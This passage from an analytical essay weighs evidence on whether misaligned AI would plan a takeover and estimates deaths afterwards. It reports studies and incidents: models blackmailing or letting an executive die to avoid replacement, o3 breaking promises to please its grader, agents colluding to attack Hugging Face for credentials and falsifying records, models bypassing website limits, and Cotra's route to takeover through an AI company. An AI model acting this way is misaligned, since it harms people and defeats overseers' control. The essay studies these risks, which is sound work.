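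There is still dispute over whether these preferences amount to values. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on the same method, notes the common view that a model's answers merely reflect its training data. A model that absorbed one consistent set of opinions from training could rank events without wanting any of them. The averaging also hides some kinds of inconsistency. For example, a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between the two.

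A more serious limitation for the argument about weapons is that the models only had to state a preference, without having to act on it or give anything up for it.

### Inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what models do when they get things wrong. They gave models science and general knowledge questions, programming jobs and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. They then divided the error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias, and one that scatters its answers has mostly variance. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

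incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

If a system consistently pursued the wrong goal, most of its error would come from bias. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which partly explains this pattern, but it also held across repeated attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

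Model size had a mixed effect on how coherent errors were. In one family of models, the larger ones made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

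Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would make a carefully planned takeover less likely, but it is less reassuring about how much damage AI could do.

However, their measure of incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 10, and a larger one has 1 and 4. The larger model has a quarter of the total error, but its incoherence is 80% rather than 50%. A planner needs to be reliable enough to finish its plan, and incoherence doesn't measure that reliability.

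The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues think training had not taught the models to aim at anything else. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could dominate as models become more capable. The commercial models they tested were all from 2025.

The two studies can be reconciled, because a person can have firm views about how the world should be and still manage a long project badly. The argument about weapons requires a planner with both firm views and the ability to complete a long project.

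### Aiming at the grader

Developers often train models with an automated grader that scores the models' work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what the developers want. While the two match, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one it has learned.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows the wishes of its grader or those of OpenAI's leadership. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents claiming that the grader preferred one thing and the leadership the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. If the copies then behaved differently, the difference would show whose wishes the model followed. The first tests used trivial choices of programming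 style, such as single or double quotation marks.

The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and European law, showed much less change, so the models had not simply become more sensitive to authority in general.

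In the next, more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

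The late version was therefore very honest or very dishonest depending on which it predicted would score well. A test that involved falsifying reports gave a similar result.

This evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that the invented documents had unintended effects on the models.

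Still, a wish to please the grader is the closest thing in these studies to an aim that carries over from one task to another. How dangerous it would be depends on why the model has it. A model that valued only its score on the present task would have little use for power that lasted beyond it. But a model might also seek high scores to keep developers from changing it, so that it could pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish between these two motives. They add that a model with either motive might eventually try to take control of the reward process, and people would then be obstacles.

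### A test in which a person could die

In 2025 Anthropic tested how models from several companies would behave as office assistants whose position was under threat. The models could read a fictional company's emails and act without approval. The Jerusalem Post describes a run in which Claude Opus 4 learned from the emails that it might be shut down and threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Blackmail and similar misconduct occurred in up to 96% of tests. Such behavior was most likely when the model faced replacement or when its assigned goals conflicted.

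In the most extreme test, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a room with deadly conditions. An automatic system called for help, and the model could let the executive die by canceling the call. Most of the models were willing to do so, though the 96% figure is for blackmail, not this test.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of a report in which Anthropic attributes the harmful choices to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion. If that is right, this is the clearest example of the behavior the argument depends on, because the models treated a person as an obstacle and accepted that removing him meant his death. Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no such case outside tests.

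One objection is that the scenarios were too artificial to show much about ordinary use. Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic’s Claude AI model* reports that researchers built them to probe worst-case behaviour. Real assistants rarely find a threat to their existence, a compromising secret and a way to exploit it in the same inbox. In the test involving the executive's accident, the model only had to cancel a call for help. That takes no planning, so the test is poor evidence that a model could organize a killing, let alone choose among weapons.

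Another objection is that the models may have been imitating AI systems in stories. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now believes the blackmail originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If so, what looked like instrumental reasoning may have been part of the imitation.

That explanation does not make the behaviour any safer, and it weakens the prediction about fallout. A system that copied fictional machines, such as the one in the *Terminator* films, might start a nuclear war even if the war would destroy things it needed.

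Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. In a 2026 follow-up, it describes substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but also new kinds of misconduct, such as altering records, hiding a change to a program and coaching a human go-between. Højmark and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the progress, since a model might behave well on a familiar test because it has learned what the test rewards.

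### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tests in which tens of thousands of AI agents tried to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 made contact on an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

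The trouble began with tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete. Many agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for recruitment. Each agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the results in detail.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
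| Learning about the automated scorer, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

To get a passing score, two-thirds of the agents sought infrastructure or login details far beyond their task. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts.

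The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their instructions, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One reasoned that the attack was out of bounds but that the task was impossible, and wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because that would mean manipulating a real person.

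The agents' reasoning otherwise rarely mentioned people. They often thought about how to get past automated checks, but METR found only rare, weak signs that they reasoned about how to deceive humans. Between three and six agents considered warning a human about what was happening, but none did. One thought that reporting the problem wasn't its task. This is closer to indifference than hostility, and it suggests that a system can seriously harm people's interests without treating anyone as an enemy.

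The attack makes *The Hot Mess of AI* less reassuring. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts at a question reduces variance, but they doubted that this would work for actions in the world, which often can't be undone. The Hugging Face agents partly got around this limit by repeating one another's experiments, correcting false reports and handing unfinished work to agents with more time left. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

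But combining attempts does not reduce bias, and a shared mistake made this persistent, well-organized group very inefficient. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI was not running any such check, so they could have got perfect scores by submitting what they had. Instead they spent days on an elaborate attack, and several agents wrecked their own runs in the process.

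The incident alarmed Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators. She wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. These agents might recruit later, more capable models and weaken the company's security. If the company handed over more and more of its work, the agents could gain control of it, then seize military power once governments depended on the company's systems.

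Until that last step, the route Cotra describes is a clean method. The group gains control by corrupting institutions that people continue to run, and it has strong reason to keep the data centres intact. Cotra acknowledges that the agents in July were not pursuing a long-term plan like this. A commenter on her post questioned whether "rogue agency" was the right description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete a task.

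METR's findings have limits too. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records, and the agents had falsified parts of some of them. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Restrictions on live websites

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 were much smaller. According to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026), Claude models exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have and bypassed restrictions on public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the incidents less severe than earlier ones. The company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During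 Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

In the strangest case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description, which is impossible for a language model. The tip could have misdirected a murder investigation, but nothing in the report suggests that this was the model's goal. The case looks more like an accident, as Hägele and colleagues describe it, than a plan.

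Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes a search of the company's recent test records for escape attempts. In tests that used its own containment software, the company found no model that had broken through to reach outside systems. It did find models using gaps that staff had left by mistake. Using openings they came across requires much less foresight than a takeover.

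### What an efficient planner would do differently

All these systems worked around restrictions for narrow ends, such as a score or a completed form. In the incidents on the real internet, the systems had no plan to harm people and no aim much beyond the task. The strongest evidence of willingness to let someone die comes from a contrived test, and the evidence about nuclear weapons comes from war games, which are also contrived.

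Evidence for a far-reaching aim would be stronger if a system pursued the same unintended end across unrelated tasks, even when no grader was involved. It would be stronger still if the system accepted worse scores now to gain influence later. Some of the Hugging Face agents did sacrifice their own scores, but they did it to help other agents score well in the same test.

A separate experiment could test whether an agent avoids damage for efficiency or because it objects to causing it. Researchers could give the agent two ways around a restriction inside a sealed computer system, one of which damages machines, and vary whether the agent would need those machines later. An efficient planner should spare the machines only when it needs them, while an agent that objects to damage should spare them every time. During the July attack, one agent chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines,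 citing the "huge ethical risks", so its restraint is evidence of an ethical objection rather than efficient planning.

Other results would be evidence against the planner hypothesis. Agents might stop working around restrictions once they learned that the score no longer mattered. They might also keep respecting restrictions under pressure and regardless of how researchers described the situation. Newer models' errors might still become less consistent as tasks got longer, even when the models worked in groups.

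Good behaviour alone would be harder to interpret, because a capable planner would have reason to behave well while people were watching. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognize when a test is meant to catch them. METR could reconstruct the agents' motives in July largely because the agents had written down their reasoning, including their doubts. Investigators would have much less evidence about the motives of a system that didn't reveal its reasoning.

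## What experts estimate about deaths after an AI takeover

Several writers have guessed how many people an AI takeover would kill, which experiments on current systems can't show. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of all living people would die. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. Both figures apply only if a takeover happens, so they don't measure how likely one is.

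"About half" is an average over many possible outcomes. A coin toss between everyone living and everyone dying would give the same average as a certainty that exactly half would die. Greenblatt's sum is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The 0.25 is the chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects 35% of people to die on average.

### Greenblatt's three causes

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
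|---|---|---|
| Killing that helps the AI win or keep power | 5% | 25% of people on average |
| Side effects of industrial growth | 15% | 30% of people on average |
| An active wish to kill people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |

The figures for winning or keeping power assume that industrial growth doesn't cause extinction. The causes also overlap, so the average death tolls can't simply be added together.

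Greenblatt thinks that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably just by expanding its industry. But like Christiano, he thinks sparing people would use far less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, so a very weak motive could be enough. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have such a motive. It might care slightly about people, or other powerful beings, such as aliens, might reward it for keeping people alive.

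Greenblatt then allows about a 15% chance that the motive would fail. Like Christiano, he mentions impatience and competition between AI systems as reasons. An AI might also neglect to save people, since even human organizations rarely do well at things they care very little about. The chance that the AI has a motive and acts on it successfully is therefore 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. That leaves a 28% chance that a large share of humanity dies, which Greenblatt lowers to about 25% because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly.

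An AI's active wish to kill people contributes least to Greenblatt's estimate. People feature heavily in training data, so an AI could develop strong preferences about them, some of which might be deadly. Greenblatt also counts it as death if an AI alters people without their consent until they are effectively someone else. But he thinks an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on ones less specific to the humans alive at the time.

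Killing to win or keep power is the cause of death most closely connected to mass-casualty weapons, and Greenblatt is very unsure how many people would die this way. Like Christiano, he expects more deaths if the AI systems are weaker. He also thinks that a larger number of rogue AI systems would make it more likely that one of them would benefit from mass death.

Killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies while it still needed them. In the comments on his notes, Greenblatt pointed out that coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Several readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI might not. He replied that killing people early could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI that waited could keep gaining power. When another reader brought up nuclear war, he guessed that a large one would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

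Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%, and his estimate of the chance that it would cause something like extinction from 15% to 25%. If his other figures stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would be about a third, and the average death toll would be about 56% of humanity.

### Why other estimates differ

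Christiano reaches almost the same total. In his reply to Soares, he wrote that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was closer to 50% than 99%. In separate guesses from 2023, he put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%, which implies a 50% chance that most people would die if a takeover happened. He puts more weight than Greenblatt on fighting between AI systems.

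Christiano has since become more worried about how soon people could lose control. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of this in the very near term. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that "most people could die" if people permanently lost control of superintelligence. This is consistent with his earlier estimate of 50% but isn't a new estimate.

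Levin, who responded to Greenblatt in 2026, expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover. He gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive population, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures produce his 89% if every takeover falls into the first two groups and the second group has an average death toll of half:

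(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89.

So Levin's estimate seems to imply almost no chance that a takeover would kill very few people. Moving 10 of the 63 percentage points into that category would lower the average death toll to about 70%.

Levin expects extreme outcomes because he thinks people would resist desperately if an AI's industry threatened to make the Earth uninhabitable. He thinks the AI would then either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. He also thinks that armies, hospitals and power grids can hold off disaster until they fail, after which deaths rise very quickly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

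One weakness of the comparison is that passengers are all in the same aircraft, while people are spread across the world, which is why RAND expected some to survive even terrible catastrophes. Levin's argument about resistance is stronger, but it assumes that people realize what is happening while they can still fight. They might not get that chance if an AI gained control gradually.

Levin also expects some misaligned AI systems to behave irrationally, and perhaps to kill everyone even at great risk to themselves. Such behavior would raise the death toll and weaken the case against fallout, which assumes that the AI plans well.

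Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it with anything like today's methods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate of doom as above 95%, though this is not specifically the chance of extinction after a takeover. They disagree with Greenblatt mainly about his 85% estimate. Greenblatt's reasoning also implies extinction if an AI has no motive to spare people.

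Greenblatt's fairly hopeful estimate becomes very pessimistic if one number changes. One reader of his notes accepted the structure of his argument but put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10 to 15%. At 15%, the chance that the AI has this motive and that it works is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 13%. That leaves an 87% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, before any allowance for AI systems that don't want to expand.

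Another reader questioned what slight caring would achieve. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents may buy only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer people to survive but prefer an extra galaxy even more, and a billionth of everything it could reach might amount to a galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up that billionth, however much it turned out to be. He thinks people often care this way, since few would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The reader thought this was a poor guide to how an advanced AI would choose.

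Greenblatt and Soares also disagree partly because they define death differently. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store records of human brains and sell them to aliens, but he would still say it had killed us. Greenblatt doesn't count people as dead if they survive as digital copies and would be content with that on reflection.

### What surveys of researchers asked

Surveys collect more opinions, but they usually ask a different question. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One version of its question asked how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median answer was 5% and the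 mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

This question combined extinction with disempowerment, set no deadline, and didn't ask respondents to assume a takeover. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of a takeover, which would permanently disempower humanity, and agrees with Greenblatt that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction. If she sees no other danger from AI, she should answer 10%, and readers couldn't tell from that answer that she thinks extinction is only 2.5% likely.

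Kauk was still using the 2023 results for comparison in November 2026. Grace ran another round in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Other recent surveys cover different questions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People could hold that policy view for many reasons.

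A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential risk was not the main worry for most of them. This is consistent with the 2023 survey, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about harm AI is already doing.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. The examples of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths and financial losses of more than $100 billion, so a failure that killed nobody could qualify. Even a million deaths would be a tiny fraction of the toll in Greenblatt's estimate.

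### How far to trust the numbers

There has never been an AI takeover, so nobody has a track record of predicting one or its death toll. Christiano warned that his own answer to such questions might be 33% one day and 66% the next. Greenblatt called his notes low-effort and very speculative, and thought that the difference between 25% and 90% expected deaths probably shouldn't change what people do about AI. According to Axios, a 10% estimate from an AI company's researcher can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

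Differing definitions also make the estimates harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano's 46% alongside Yudkowsky's estimate, while warning that people use "doom" to mean different things. Christiano was estimating the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That included takeovers in which most people survive, as well as dystopias and disasters without any takeover. He put the chance of most people dying because of a takeover at 11%.

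The choice of respondents can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event on the subject where organizers asked the audience a version of the 2023 question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be unusually worried.

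The detailed estimates of deaths after a takeover come from an even smaller group of people. Their estimates aren't independent, because Greenblatt drew on earlier discussions of the subject, Levin was answering Greenblatt, and Christiano and Soares had debated each other. Language models are an extreme example of the same problem. When Kauk put the survey question to 241 of them, the median answer was 10%, and the answers varied far less than those of the human researchers. He thinks the answers probably repeated what people had written, including the results of earlier surveys.

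### No question about weapons

None of these surveys included a question about how a misaligned AI would kill people, or whether it would try to keep land and machines usable. Kauk came closest to asking how a disaster might happen, by having the models choose its primary cause from four options. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of their answers, but that doesn't show whether the AI would use a weapon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has a category for weapons, but it also includes cyberattacks.

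Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who answered the 2023 survey, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Grace replied that it was still important to know whether most AI researchers were concerned about existential risk. Her survey can help answer that, but even a respondent who was certain of extinction might have expected an AI to avoid nuclear weapons, or never have considered whether it would use them.
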